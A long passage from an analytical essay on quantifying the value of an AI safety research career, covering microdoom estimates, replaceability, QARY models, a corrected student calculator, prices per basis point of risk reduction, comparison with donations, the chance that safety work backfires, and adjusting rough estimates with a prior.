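Jurkovic's percentiles show how that difference could vary. A median researcher averts 31 microdooms. If their replacement would come from the 40th percentile and avert 24, the median researcher adds 7, or 23% of their total. A researcher at the 90th percentile averts 269. If their replacement would come from the 80th percentile and avert 106, they add 163, or 61%. Typical researchers are easy to replace because many others are about as good. These examples assume employers can rank candidates accurately, which they can't.

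The estimate also depends on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose the runner-up would have achieved 90% as much in the post as the person hired, but does safety work elsewhere worth 40% as much as the hired person's work. The hired person then adds 50% of the value of their own work, made up of the 10% difference in the post and the 40% from the runner-up's other work. If the runner-up leaves the field, the hired person adds only the 10%.

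According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications for fellowships at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of working researchers grows by a factor of 1.25. Hazem takes this as a sign that newcomers aren't fully replaceable, but it could equally be a sign that they are. If both trends continued for three years, the number of applicants per working researcher would triple, and there would be more runners-up for each successful applicant. Hazem's reading holds only if few of the extra applicants are good enough to hire.

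Interviews with employers suggest that this adjustment depends on seniority. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only candidates who could work almost independently. A junior who takes a supervised place therefore probably keeps another junior out, while a senior researcher who can supervise others creates places. If a senior researcher supervises three juniors who would otherwise have left the field, and each does 30% as much work as an average researcher, the supervision adds 0.9 of an average researcher's work to the supervisor's own.

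Training programmes usually report how many of their alumni find jobs. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded active start-ups in the area. The 80% doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway, or how many took jobs that other people wanted. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. The share who became founders is better evidence of added impact, because a new organisation can create jobs, though it also competes with existing ones for scarce senior staff.

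### Years available

A student has to finish a degree before contributing, and that delay matters a great deal if dangerous AI is close. The table extends the last section's example, with a field of 2,000 people growing by 21% a year and both P and d at 5%. The last column uses Hazem's productivity weights for a new graduate: 0.3 of the field's average for the first two years, 0.7 for the next two, and 0.8 after that. None of the figures are adjusted for replaceability.

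| Years until dangerous AI | Average researcher already in the field | Average researcher starting in three years | New graduate starting in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

An early arrival makes each year of work more valuable but leaves the student few or no years to work, while a late arrival gives them a full career in a field that has grown very large.

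Someone who is unsure of the date should average the results for different dates. If three years and twenty years are equally likely, the average researcher starting in three years averts 0.07 microdooms in expectation. Picking a date in between, such as ten years, would give 0.39.

### Research years as a unit

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models that compare training programmes without estimating risk. The models count quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist at peak productivity and of average ability for the machine learning community. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which is the ability of AI systems to resist inputs designed to fool them.

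Other work counts for more or less than this. An hour of a professor's time is worth ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student is worth a tenth of one. For a whole career:

**QARYs = researcher type × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt**

The integral runs over the next 60 years, and a programme's benefit is the difference between its participants' QARYs with and without it. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Each is expected to produce 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme they would work on topics with no relevance to safety, so the total gain is 11.6 QARYs.

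The model applies a time discount that makes research done a year from now 20% less valuable than research done today. At that rate, a forty-year career starting now is worth about 4.5 years of work at today's value, and the same career starting in eight years is worth 0.75. The next table shows the model's results before and after including this discount, changes in productivity with age, and the chance that people leave AI research.

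| Programme | QARYs before | QARYs after |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | 3,100 | 43 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | 340 | 6.4 |
| Student group at a top university | 980 | 50 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 900 | 17 |

The student group loses least from discounting because some of its members are already PhD students and will start research soon. It ranks first with a very high discount and joint last with a very low one.

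A 20% discount can be justified because new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so people who arrive early influence everyone who follows. If work on a topic had begun a year earlier, the topic might now have 20% more researchers. The per-doubling formula counts a year of work the same whenever it happens before dangerous AI arrives, so the discount makes sense only for work that attracts or guides later work. Some people would put the discount below zero, because the most useful safety research may require studying more advanced AI systems.

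QARYs are also easy to confuse with the researcher-years in the formula above. The model includes a hypothetical scientist with ten times average ability, working on a topic with ten times the usual relevance, who produces 84 QARYs in one year. Entering 84 as q in a field with a total of 15,000 ordinary researcher-years would credit that scientist with more than half a percent of everything the field had ever done. The model counts only technical research, so it assigns zero QARYs to a career in policy.

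### The 2026 calculator

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, built a calculator that combines most of these adjustments. It estimates the value of a student who graduates in May 2029 and works on AI safety until human-level AI arrives, around 2033. Its defaults are meant to be sceptical.

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling total research | 5% |
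| Working years | 3.6 |
| Quality-adjusted researcher-years | 1.7 |
| The field's total researcher-years | About 15,000 |
| Counterfactual share | 30% |
| People at stake | About 90 billion |
| Cost per life saved through GiveWell | $4,000 |

The 1.7 comes from two years at 0.3 and 1.6 years at 0.7. The 90 billion starts from 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance per generation of extinction from something other than AI, which gives 165 billion future people. Hazem halves this because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe, and adding the eight billion people now alive brings it to about 90 billion. The halving makes sense for a collapse of civilisation but not for extinction, whose probability forecasters estimated in the tournament behind some of the calculator's other risk options.

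Hazem reports that the career is worth as much as $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, but the printed inputs give about half that. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 achieves 0.016% of a doubling. Multiplying by 5% and 0.75% gives 0.061 microdooms, and the counterfactual share reduces this to 0.018. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million in donations.

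Part of the calculator discounts GiveWell donations to 74% of their face value, because AI might soon end global poverty anyway or kill the people the donations saved. This discount raises the cost per life to $5,400, but it doesn't explain the gap. Hazem applies the discount afterwards, to convert the $13.6 million into the $18.4 million a donor would have to give in mid-career to do as much good.

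The most likely cause of the discrepancy is the value used for the effect of a doubling. At 10% instead of 5%, the formula gives $13.2 million, close to the printed total. Hazem's test also suggests a default above 5%. With a 5% default, lowering the input to 3% should cut the equivalent yearly donation from $5.1 million to $3.1 million, but the post gives $1 million. In a comment, Hazem refers to 7%, which would produce $9.3 million. Forgetting to halve the number of future people would give $12.7 million, which is also close to the printed total. The post doesn't show the intermediate steps, so the cause is uncertain.

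A larger error came to light in May 2026. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but one of its members replied that this was lower than even the lowest individual forecast. Samotsvety (2022) had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. The calculator also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, but the group's actual forecast was from January 2023.

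Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and help with the calculations, probably had not checked the 0.75% figure, and could not say where it came from. Hazem added a correction, warned that other figures were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the result by 33. The career then averts 0.61 microdooms and is worth about $220 million when calculated from the printed inputs, or $450 million when the published total is scaled up. But a takeover that left people alive would kill fewer present people than the calculator assumes, so the larger figures should be recalculated with a different estimate of what would be lost.

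Even after the correction, the calculator uses two different time periods. Its risk estimate covers AI that arrives at any time before 2100, while its 15,000 researcher-years cover only research done by about 2033. If dangerous AI arrives in 2070, the field will probably have done far more work by then, and the student's 1.7 years will be a much smaller part of it.

It also assumes that safety research always helps. Michael Dickens, a commenter, called this the biggest omission, because he believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, wrote that the hard part of such a career is making its effect positive, since even useless work is a distraction. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that doubling the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction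 is then 8%, a fifth less than if the work were certain to help. It would be zero for someone who thought harm and benefit equally likely and equally large.

### Estimating the days gained

The bottom-up tool in *The impact you might have working on AI safety* takes one probability distribution for when dangerous AI will arrive and another for when researchers will solve alignment. Alignment is the problem of making such AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

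During their career, a person speeds up alignment research by their organisation's share of the field's progress, multiplied by how much faster the organisation moves because of them. Suppose an organisation produces 5% of the field's progress and moves 1% faster than it would have with the person's replacement. The whole field then moves 0.05% faster, which brings the solution forward by 1.8 days over a ten-year career. In the last section's example, bringing the solution forward by a day averted 14 microdooms, so this career averts about 25.

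This person contributes as much as an average member of a field of 2,000. But with a 10% risk and a 5% reduction per doubling, the formula based on accumulated work gives only 1.1 microdooms for the same ten years. The bottom-up example gives a much higher figure because it assumes that researchers will certainly solve the problem within 20 years, and that the AI could arrive on any day in that period. Doubling the field's speed for ten years could then bring the solution forward by a decade and cut the risk by as much as five percentage points, compared with half a percentage point under the per-doubling formula. Someone who finds it easier to estimate days still has to estimate how likely researchers are to solve the problem at all.

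The tool also treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, so it assigns no value to research that makes a catastrophe less likely without bringing a full solution closer. It assumes that a solution must be cheap enough for every developer to adopt, and it ignores anything after 2100. It can, however, account for work that speeds up AI itself. If a project brings both the solution and the AI forward by two days, the benefit roughly cancels out.

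### When AI systems do the research

The bottom-up tool assumes that progress in AI doesn't speed up safety research. Its creator acknowledged in *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* that this is very inaccurate, but had no simple way to model the effect. The assumption has become harder to defend as AI systems have taken over parts of safety research.

Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that the way they worked had completely changed within three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that write entire software features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the AI had designed something badly, while juniors often accepted its code and left others to rewrite it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, a period that includes 2029, when Hazem's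 student would graduate.

Under the per-doubling formula used in the earlier table, an average researcher averts 0.56 microdooms over ten years, because the field has done about 64,000 researcher-years of work by the end. If AI systems add the equivalent of another 100,000, the same ten years avert only 0.22. If instead AI makes every human researcher equally more productive, the person's output and the field's total grow together, and the person's share of the total hardly changes. A person gains from automation only by using it better than their colleagues do, and Teichman's interviews suggest that new graduates mostly don't. For them, even Hazem's weight of 0.3 for the first two years may be too high.

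Human work could matter more if it improves what the AI systems do. Making 100,000 automated researcher-years 0.01% more useful is worth ten researcher-years, as much as the whole ten-year career. This might mean finding ways to check the systems' results or choosing better questions for them to study. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. At the time, these organisations mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing programme. His report summarises impressions from interviews, and the employers' expectations could be wrong.

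Researchers disagree about whether automated alignment research will work. If it does, it could solve problems that a student starting now would have spent decades on, and most of the value of that student's career would come from the years before that happened. If nobody can tell whether the AI's research is sound, skilled human reviewers will be scarce and each will matter more. A person planning a career could estimate its value in both cases and weight each estimate by how likely they think that case is.

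### Published estimates in microdooms

The published figures range from 0.01 to 286 microdooms, partly because they describe different people. Jurkovic's logarithmic estimate of 49 is about 2,700 times the 0.018 that Hazem's printed inputs produce. Productivity and replaceability account for a factor of 7. Jurkovic assumes that each doubling removes 1.2 percentage points of risk and Hazem assumes 0.0375, which accounts for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of 12 arises because Jurkovic compares one person with a field of 350, while Hazem compares 3.6 years of work with 15,000 years.

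Only Hazem's figures adjust for productivity and replaceability. They also include AI catastrophes from which humanity might recover, so they aren't strictly microdooms. Taylor's figure still has to be multiplied by the probability that AI systems would have harmful goals.

| Estimate | Microdooms | Whose contribution | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, Pareto mean | 286 | Average of 350 people already in the field | The field lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points |
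| Taylor, before multiplying | 100 | Average of 1,000 people | The field has a 10% chance of averting disaster |
| Jurkovic, logarithmic | 49 | Next person after 350 | 100,000 people would lower existential risk by 20 points |
| Jurkovic, Pareto median | 31 | Median of 350 people already in the field | Same as for the mean |
| Jurkovic, linear | 10 | Average recruit as the field grows to 10,000 | The growth lowers existential risk by 10 points |
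| LessWrong, April 2026, median case | 10 | Average of 2,500 people over 5 years | The field lowers extinction risk by 2.5 points in expectation |
| Hazem, recalculated with a 25% risk | 0.61 | New graduate working 3.6 years | The risk is of an AI takeover by 2100 |
| Hazem, implied by the $13.6 million | 0.038 | New graduate working 3.6 years | 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe |
| Hazem, recalculated from printed inputs | 0.018 | New graduate working 3.6 years | 0.75% risk, with 5% removed per doubling |
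| LessWrong, April 2026, low case | 0.01 | Average of 10,000 people over 20 years | The field lowers extinction risk by 0.01 points in expectation |

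## Prices for risk reduction and comparison with donations

Funders usually price risk reduction in dollars per basis point, the cost of lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000. Published prices run from under $2 million to more than $70 billion, partly because the people quoting them are answering different questions. The researcher Nuño Sempere separates three of these in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which SoGive commissioned:

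- **Survival value.** How much is averting a basis point worth? The answer is the number of lives multiplied by what people would pay for them, perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 per year of life.
- **Break-even price.** At what price does risk reduction save lives as cheaply as the best global health charities? The answer is the number of lives multiplied by about $5,000.
- **Purchase price.** What is the least a funder has to pay for the next basis point? The answer depends on which projects are available and doesn't involve the number of lives.

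Suppose a foundation has $300 million and counts only people now alive. It can fund three projects that each avert one basis point of existential risk, at $100 million, $200 million and $1 billion. Averting a basis point saves 800,000 present lives, or roughly 30 million years of life, so its survival value at $100,000 a year is about $3 trillion. The break-even price for a basis point is $4 billion. All three projects cost less than either figure, so neither figure helps the foundation choose between them. It should fund the two cheaper projects, which use up its money, and pay no more than $200 million for a basis point.

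If the foundation counts 100 trillion future people, the break-even price rises to $50 trillion, about half the world's yearly output, but the foundation still shouldn't pay more than $200 million.

Sempere suspects that people have overvalued projects aimed at the far future by confusing what a basis point of existential risk reduction is worth with what it costs. For comparison, he once estimated that a good pair of headphones was worth at least $6,000 to him in better mood and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500.

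A donor choosing between malaria nets and risk reduction needs the break-even price. Large funders sometimes avoid that choice by splitting their budgets. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra describes how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divided its giving between the long-term future, people alive today, and a budget that also counts animals. Allocating money by expected stakes would have sent all of it to the long-term future. With separate budgets, the staff who spend the long-term budget need only the purchase price.

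### What the published prices measure

Governments estimate survival value when they put a value on life. According to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, US agencies routinely value an average American's life at $10 million or more when they set safety policy. At that rate, averting one basis point of extinction risk is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the country. In a similar model, society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19 at a death rate of 0.44%. The United States actually spent about 4%.

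Cotra's figure is $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Sempere reads it as the threshold for beating global health work, but Open Philanthropy got it by estimating what research on faster responses to new pathogens would achieve, and it expected work on AI to be more cost-effective. The $20 billion is therefore a conservative estimate of what a basis point would cost through a programme that could absorb a lot of money. At that price, the expected cost of saving a life is $25,000 if only people alive today are counted, five times as much as with malaria nets, and $2 if 100 trillion future people are counted.

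Linch Zhang, a researcher who asked the question on an online forum in 2021, gave a purchase price of $100 million to $1 billion. He was comfortable funding projects at the lower figure and leaned against funding them at the higher one. He worked backwards from the price of a project that grantmakers had recently come to support. In 2022 he warned that the numbers were off the cuff and said he worried about people basing large decisions on them.

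Others answered Zhang with break-even prices. One gave $3.5 billion, based on the lives of people now alive, and Sempere gave more than $70 billion. SoGive later took the median of a set of such answers, £750 million (about $1 billion), as a tentative standard. The set mixes break-even and purchase prices, so it isn't clear what the median measures.

Sempere also cites default settings from a Rethink Priorities model, in which $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which is wrong. If the 0.6% is absolute, it equals 60 basis points, and the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The printed figures would require a reduction of 50 percentage points. They make the project look cheaper than Sempere's most demanding threshold, when it costs at least 25 times that threshold. Rethink Priorities offered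 the settings as an illustration, not as a price that funders should pay.

No large funder seems to have published a current price per basis point of risk reduction. Coefficient Giving's 2026 standard of $100 per healthy year applies to health grants.

### A price to accept and a price to refuse

Sempere derives one purchase price low enough that funders should be eager to pay it, and another so high that they should refuse.

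To estimate the low price, he supposes that everyone funding work on existential risk spends all their money and removes all the risk, which he thinks they would consider a good outcome. He estimates that they have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk over roughly the next century is 7% to 30%. The midpoints, $9 billion and 18.5% (1,850 basis points), give $4.9 million per basis point. His full calculation gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point.

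If funders' wealth doubled, this price would double too, and Sempere's estimate of their wealth is several years old. The price is also an average over all the risk, so funders who bought the cheapest reductions first would pay less than $5.4 million for the early ones and more for the last. A project at $5.4 million is a bargain on these assumptions, but one at $10 million could easily be worth funding too.

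Sempere bases the high price on an imagined "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. Employing 30 million people at $63,000 a year for 16 years would cost about $30 trillion, or $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction. He would reject any higher price as probably a gross waste of money, but he concedes that a small group of donors who care more about the future than governments do could in principle pay more.

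The $3 billion ceiling assumes that catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the same project removed a 20% risk, each basis point would cost $15 billion. Cotra's $20 billion is above the ceiling but within the range of $400 million to $23 billion that Sempere gives for the ceiling. The $3 billion is therefore not a sharp cut-off.

### Pricing the AI safety community

Sempere also wants the benchmark to be something funders could buy. He suggests technical AI safety research of the kind MATS supports, and prices it by dividing the AI safety community's total cost to date by the risk the community has averted.

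| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years |
| Existential risk averted | 1 basis point | 200 basis points |

The cheapest combination is $63 million for 200 basis points, or about $300,000 per basis point. The most expensive is $10.5 billion for a single basis point. Extreme inputs rarely coincide when a model samples each one separately, and Sempere reports a narrower range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

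The median of his results is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion because the community has averted almost no risk in a few samples. For a donor with a fixed sum, the average risk reduction per dollar is a better guide than either figure. Across the samples, $1 million buys an average reduction of 0.136 basis points, which is equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point.

That is the average price of past work, and the next researcher may achieve less. On Jurkovic's logarithmic curve, the next person in a field of 2,000 adds about an eighth of the average, which would raise the price from $7.4 million to about $59 million. Sempere thinks MATS probably does at least as well as the average because it selects unusually talented people. SoGive's editors suspected that the community might have averted more risk than he assumed, and done so with fewer people and shorter careers.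 They also suspected that each person might cost more.

The model includes only the good the community has done, though Sempere acknowledges that the community may also have drawn investors' attention to powerful AI. If there were an 80% chance that the community had lowered the risk by the modelled amount and a 20% chance that it had raised the risk by the same amount, the expected reduction would be 60% as large and the price two-thirds higher.

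The table collects the prices, along with Duffy's threshold converted to the same unit.

| Figure | Price per basis point | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US value of life, Americans only | $340 billion | Survival value |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Cautious purchase price for a large programme |
| Forum answer based on present lives | $3.5 billion | Break-even price |
| Sempere, price to refuse | $3 billion | Purchase price |
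| Duffy | $670 million | Price at which risk reduction is ten times as good as malaria nets |
| Zhang | $100 million–$1 billion | Purchase price |
| Rethink Priorities, corrected | $133–$333 million | Illustration |
| Sempere, AI safety community | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion | Purchase price |
| Sempere, price to accept | $5.4 million | Purchase price |

### Lives saved per $100

Greaves and MacAskill compare how many lives $100 would save if spent on risk reduction or on malaria nets. At their figure of $4,000 per life, nets save 0.025 lives per $100.

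The smaller asteroid project described earlier costs $1.2 billion and lowers extinction risk by one in 300 billion. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that reduction by multiplying a one-in-150-million chance of an impact in the next hundred years, a 1% chance that the impact would cause extinction, and the 5% of the risk they assume advance warning would remove. A hundred dollars therefore buys a reduction of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. With 10²⁴ future people, that saves about 300,000 lives in expectation.

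For pandemics, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" leaves out Millett and Snyder-Beattie's expert survey and takes the geometric mean of the other two methods, so that the highest estimate doesn't dominate. This gives an extinction risk of one in 22,000 over a century. Removing 1% of that risk would cost $250 billion and lower the probability of extinction by one in 2.2 million. Each $100 would therefore lower it by 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is equivalent to about 200 million lives if the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴.

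They have no comparable data for AI. They assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tended to give. They judge that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000.

The table adds the price per basis point and a fourth project, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which by 2012 had cost $71 million and had found most of the large asteroids near Earth.

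| Project | Price per basis point | Lives per $100, 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | $10 billion | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Spaceguard, to 2012 | $20 trillion | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Pandemic preparedness | $55 trillion | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Remaining large asteroids | $36,000 trillion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets | | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

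With 10²⁴ future people, pandemic preparedness saves eight billion times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets. Yet it costs 5,500 times as much per basis point of risk reduction as the AI work, and about 18,000 times the price at which Sempere would refuse to fund a project. On these numbers, a funder who wants to reduce existential risk shouldn't fund pandemic preparedness. When the assumed future is this large, almost any project that lowers the risk at all will save more lives per dollar than malaria nets, so that comparison is a poor reason to fund one.

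The comparison also includes long-run effects for risk reduction but not for malaria nets, as Greaves and MacAskill say. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard models of population growth to challenge the claim that preventing extinction should be the top priority for people who care equally about all generations.

As in the earlier example of a war, the comparison depends largely on whether the population recovers from a loss. If it doesn't, saving one of eight billion people adds one eight-billionth to each later generation. Averting a microdoom is then worth the same as saving 8,000 people with nets, however long the future lasts, and the break-even price stays at $4 billion per basis point. If the population always recovers, the break-even price with 100 trillion future people is $50 trillion per basis point. Greaves and MacAskill's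 AI programme, which costs $10 billion per basis point, is less cost-effective than nets in the first case and far more cost-effective in the second.

### Doing the research or paying for it

People considering a career in AI safety can also compare it with different kinds of donations. Hazem's calculator compares a career with donations to GiveWell's charities. Several readers replied that donating to AI safety would be a better alternative. Hazem had chosen GiveWell to persuade people who support global health but doubt the risk from AI, and he considered the two framings logically equivalent.

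They are equivalent ways of stating how valuable the research is, but they can lead to different career choices. Someone with a high salary can donate to either cause, so the research has to do more good than the better of the two donations.

When the alternative is to fund other safety researchers, the level of risk, the effect of doubling the field and the number of future people affect both options equally and cancel out. The yearly donation that matches a year of research is:

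**donation = K × (w × c) ÷ (v × a)**

K is the yearly cost of employing a researcher. w is the person's own productivity relative to the field's average, and c is their counterfactual share, as in the last section. v is the productivity of the researcher they would fund, and a is the share of the donation that pays for extra research instead of replacing another funder's money.

Suppose a researcher of average productivity has a counterfactual share of 50%. Suppose also that a funded researcher costs $150,000 a year and is 70% as productive as the average, and that 80% of a donation pays for extra research. To match the impact of their own research, the first researcher would need to donate $150,000 × 0.5 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8), or about $134,000 a year, on top of anything they would give from a researcher's salary.

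To compare the same career with GiveWell, we need an estimate of the risk. In the earlier example of a field of 2,000 people with ten years until dangerous AI, a year of average work averts 0.056 microdooms. Halving that for the counterfactual share leaves 0.028 microdooms, which saves 224 present lives in expectation.

| Alternative to a year of research | Only present people count | 100 trillion future people count |
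|---|---|---|
| Donating to GiveWell's charities | $1.1 million | $14 billion |
| Funding other safety researchers | $134,000 | $134,000 |

Suppose this person could earn enough elsewhere to give away $200,000 a year. Even if only present people count, doing the research is more than five times as good as giving the money to GiveWell. But giving it to AI safety is about one and a half times as good as doing the research, so someone who compared the research only with giving to GiveWell would choose the wrong job. One of Hazem's readers similarly estimated that far less than $1 million a year for AI safety would do more good than $5 million for GiveWell.

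Comparing research with donating requires using the same estimate of what the field achieves for both. The numbers above imply a price of about $480 million per basis point, which is within Zhang's range. If the person valued their research at 0.028 microdooms but used Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point, a year of work would appear to be worth a donation of only $7,600. Sempere's price is low because he assumes that each researcher averts much more risk, so the person would have to assume the same about their own work.

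The $134,000 rises for people who are hard to replace. Someone twice as productive as average, with a counterfactual share of 70%, would have to donate $375,000 a year. The required donation also rises if the field is short of people rather than money, since extra funding can't quickly fix the shortage of senior supervisors that Teichman found. If only 30% of a donation paid for extra research, the average person would have to give about $357,000 a year, and the more productive one about $1 million.

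## How far the estimates can be trusted

The comparisons between research and donations assume that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. If it raises the risk, doing the research and funding it are both harmful, and a more productive researcher does more harm.

### When safety work backfires

Hazem's odds of 90 to 10 that doubling the field would cut the risk by 10%, rather than raise it by as much, gave an expected cut of 8%. At odds of 55 to 45, the expected cut is only 1%. In general, if the work has a probability *p* of lowering the risk by *g* and otherwise raises it by *h*:

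**expected reduction = p × g − (1 − p) × h**

Lowering *p* from 90% to 85% reduces Hazem's 8% to 7%, while lowering it from 55% to 50% removes the benefit. Nobody can judge *p* that finely. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the work has to help in more than two-thirds of cases to do more good than harm on average.

In Scenario 5 of her analysis for Rethink Priorities, Duffy assumes that a project that has any effect has a 45% chance of raising existential risk, but that the increase would be only 0.1 to 0.6 times as large as the reduction would have been. If the increase and the reduction were equally large, the expected reduction would be about a quarter of her figure. She lists this limit on the harm among the assumptions that favour existential risk work.

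Dickens's worry that safety research makes AI easier to sell is plausible, because techniques that get a system to follow instructions also make it a better product. Money meant for safety can also speed up AI development. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* gives the example of Open Philanthropy's early multimillion-dollar support for OpenAI, which may have raised extinction risk by helping to build up a leading AI company.

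Safety research can also increase risk by giving developers false confidence. Suppose a new system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer released it, and safety research lowers this to 10%. The developer considers 10% acceptable and releases the system. The research cut the risk by 20 percentage points if the developer would have released the system anyway, but raised it from zero to 10% if the developer would otherwise have held it back. The research therefore lowers the expected risk only if the chance of release without it was above one in three.

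In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this kind of objection further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. If she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, safety measures might prevent small AI failures, so that the first serious failure happens when the systems are far more powerful.

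One reply is that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. They expect that even if safety kept pace on average, a temporary lapse would eventually allow a disaster.

These are reasons to expect a failure, but the argument also depends on an early failure making later ones less likely, just as a climber who breaks an ankle may give up climbing. If AI developers would carry on after a disaster, withholding safety measures could add an early disaster to the later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still right to save it. They reply that an early AI disaster might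 prompt precautions, and that a technology that looks safe attracts money and may lead to catastrophe sooner. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

Doubts about whether safety work does more good than harm apply to some kinds of work more than others. Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. A commenter on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* proposes campaigning to halt AI development as a safer choice. The post's author replies that campaigns can backfire too, for instance by attracting people willing to use violence.

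### Weak evidence and the prior

An estimate can have the right sign and still be too rough to take at face value. The best-known statement of this objection is *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He criticises donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the product as the value of a donation, without accounting for what they already knew about how much good such actions usually do (their prior).

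Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, built this preference into its rankings by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With that adjustment, three five-star reviews produce a rating of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

Karnofsky applies the same idea, with a different weight, to rough estimates of a donation's value. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the estimate. Each is weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread), so a rougher estimate leaves the result closer to the prior's mean.

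He then considers an extravagant claim that an action is worth *X*, where the prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and the claim's error has an SD of *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Bigger claims are worth less because he assumes that the error grows with the claim. Someone who instead assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, whatever its size, would value it at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as *X* increases.

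Jurkovic's estimate that the next person to join AI safety averts 49 microdooms can be adjusted in a similar way. Estimates like this tend to be wrong by some factor, so it makes sense to work in powers of ten. Suppose a person's prior is centred on 0.1 microdooms, or 10⁻¹, with an SD of one power of ten. The estimate of 49 is 10¹·⁶⁹, and suppose its error has an SD of two powers of ten. The prior then gets four times the weight:

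**0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1.69 = −0.46**

Converted back, this is a median of about 0.35 microdooms. The mean is about 2.9, eight times higher, because the distribution is skewed. A true value ten times below the median is less than one microdoom lower, while one ten times above it is several microdooms higher. The true value has an 85% chance of being below the mean. It has less than a 1% chance of being above 49 microdooms, but those cases account for more than a third of the mean.

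Someone maximising expected value should use the mean number of microdooms. Converting the average exponent back into microdooms gives a lower figure, which would undervalue the career. But the mean depends heavily on the width of the prior, and that width is hard to justify.

| SD of the prior, in powers of ten | Median, in microdooms | Mean, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
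| 2 | 2.2 | 440 |

Without a prior, the estimate's error alone would put the mean at about two million microdooms, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than one million microdooms.

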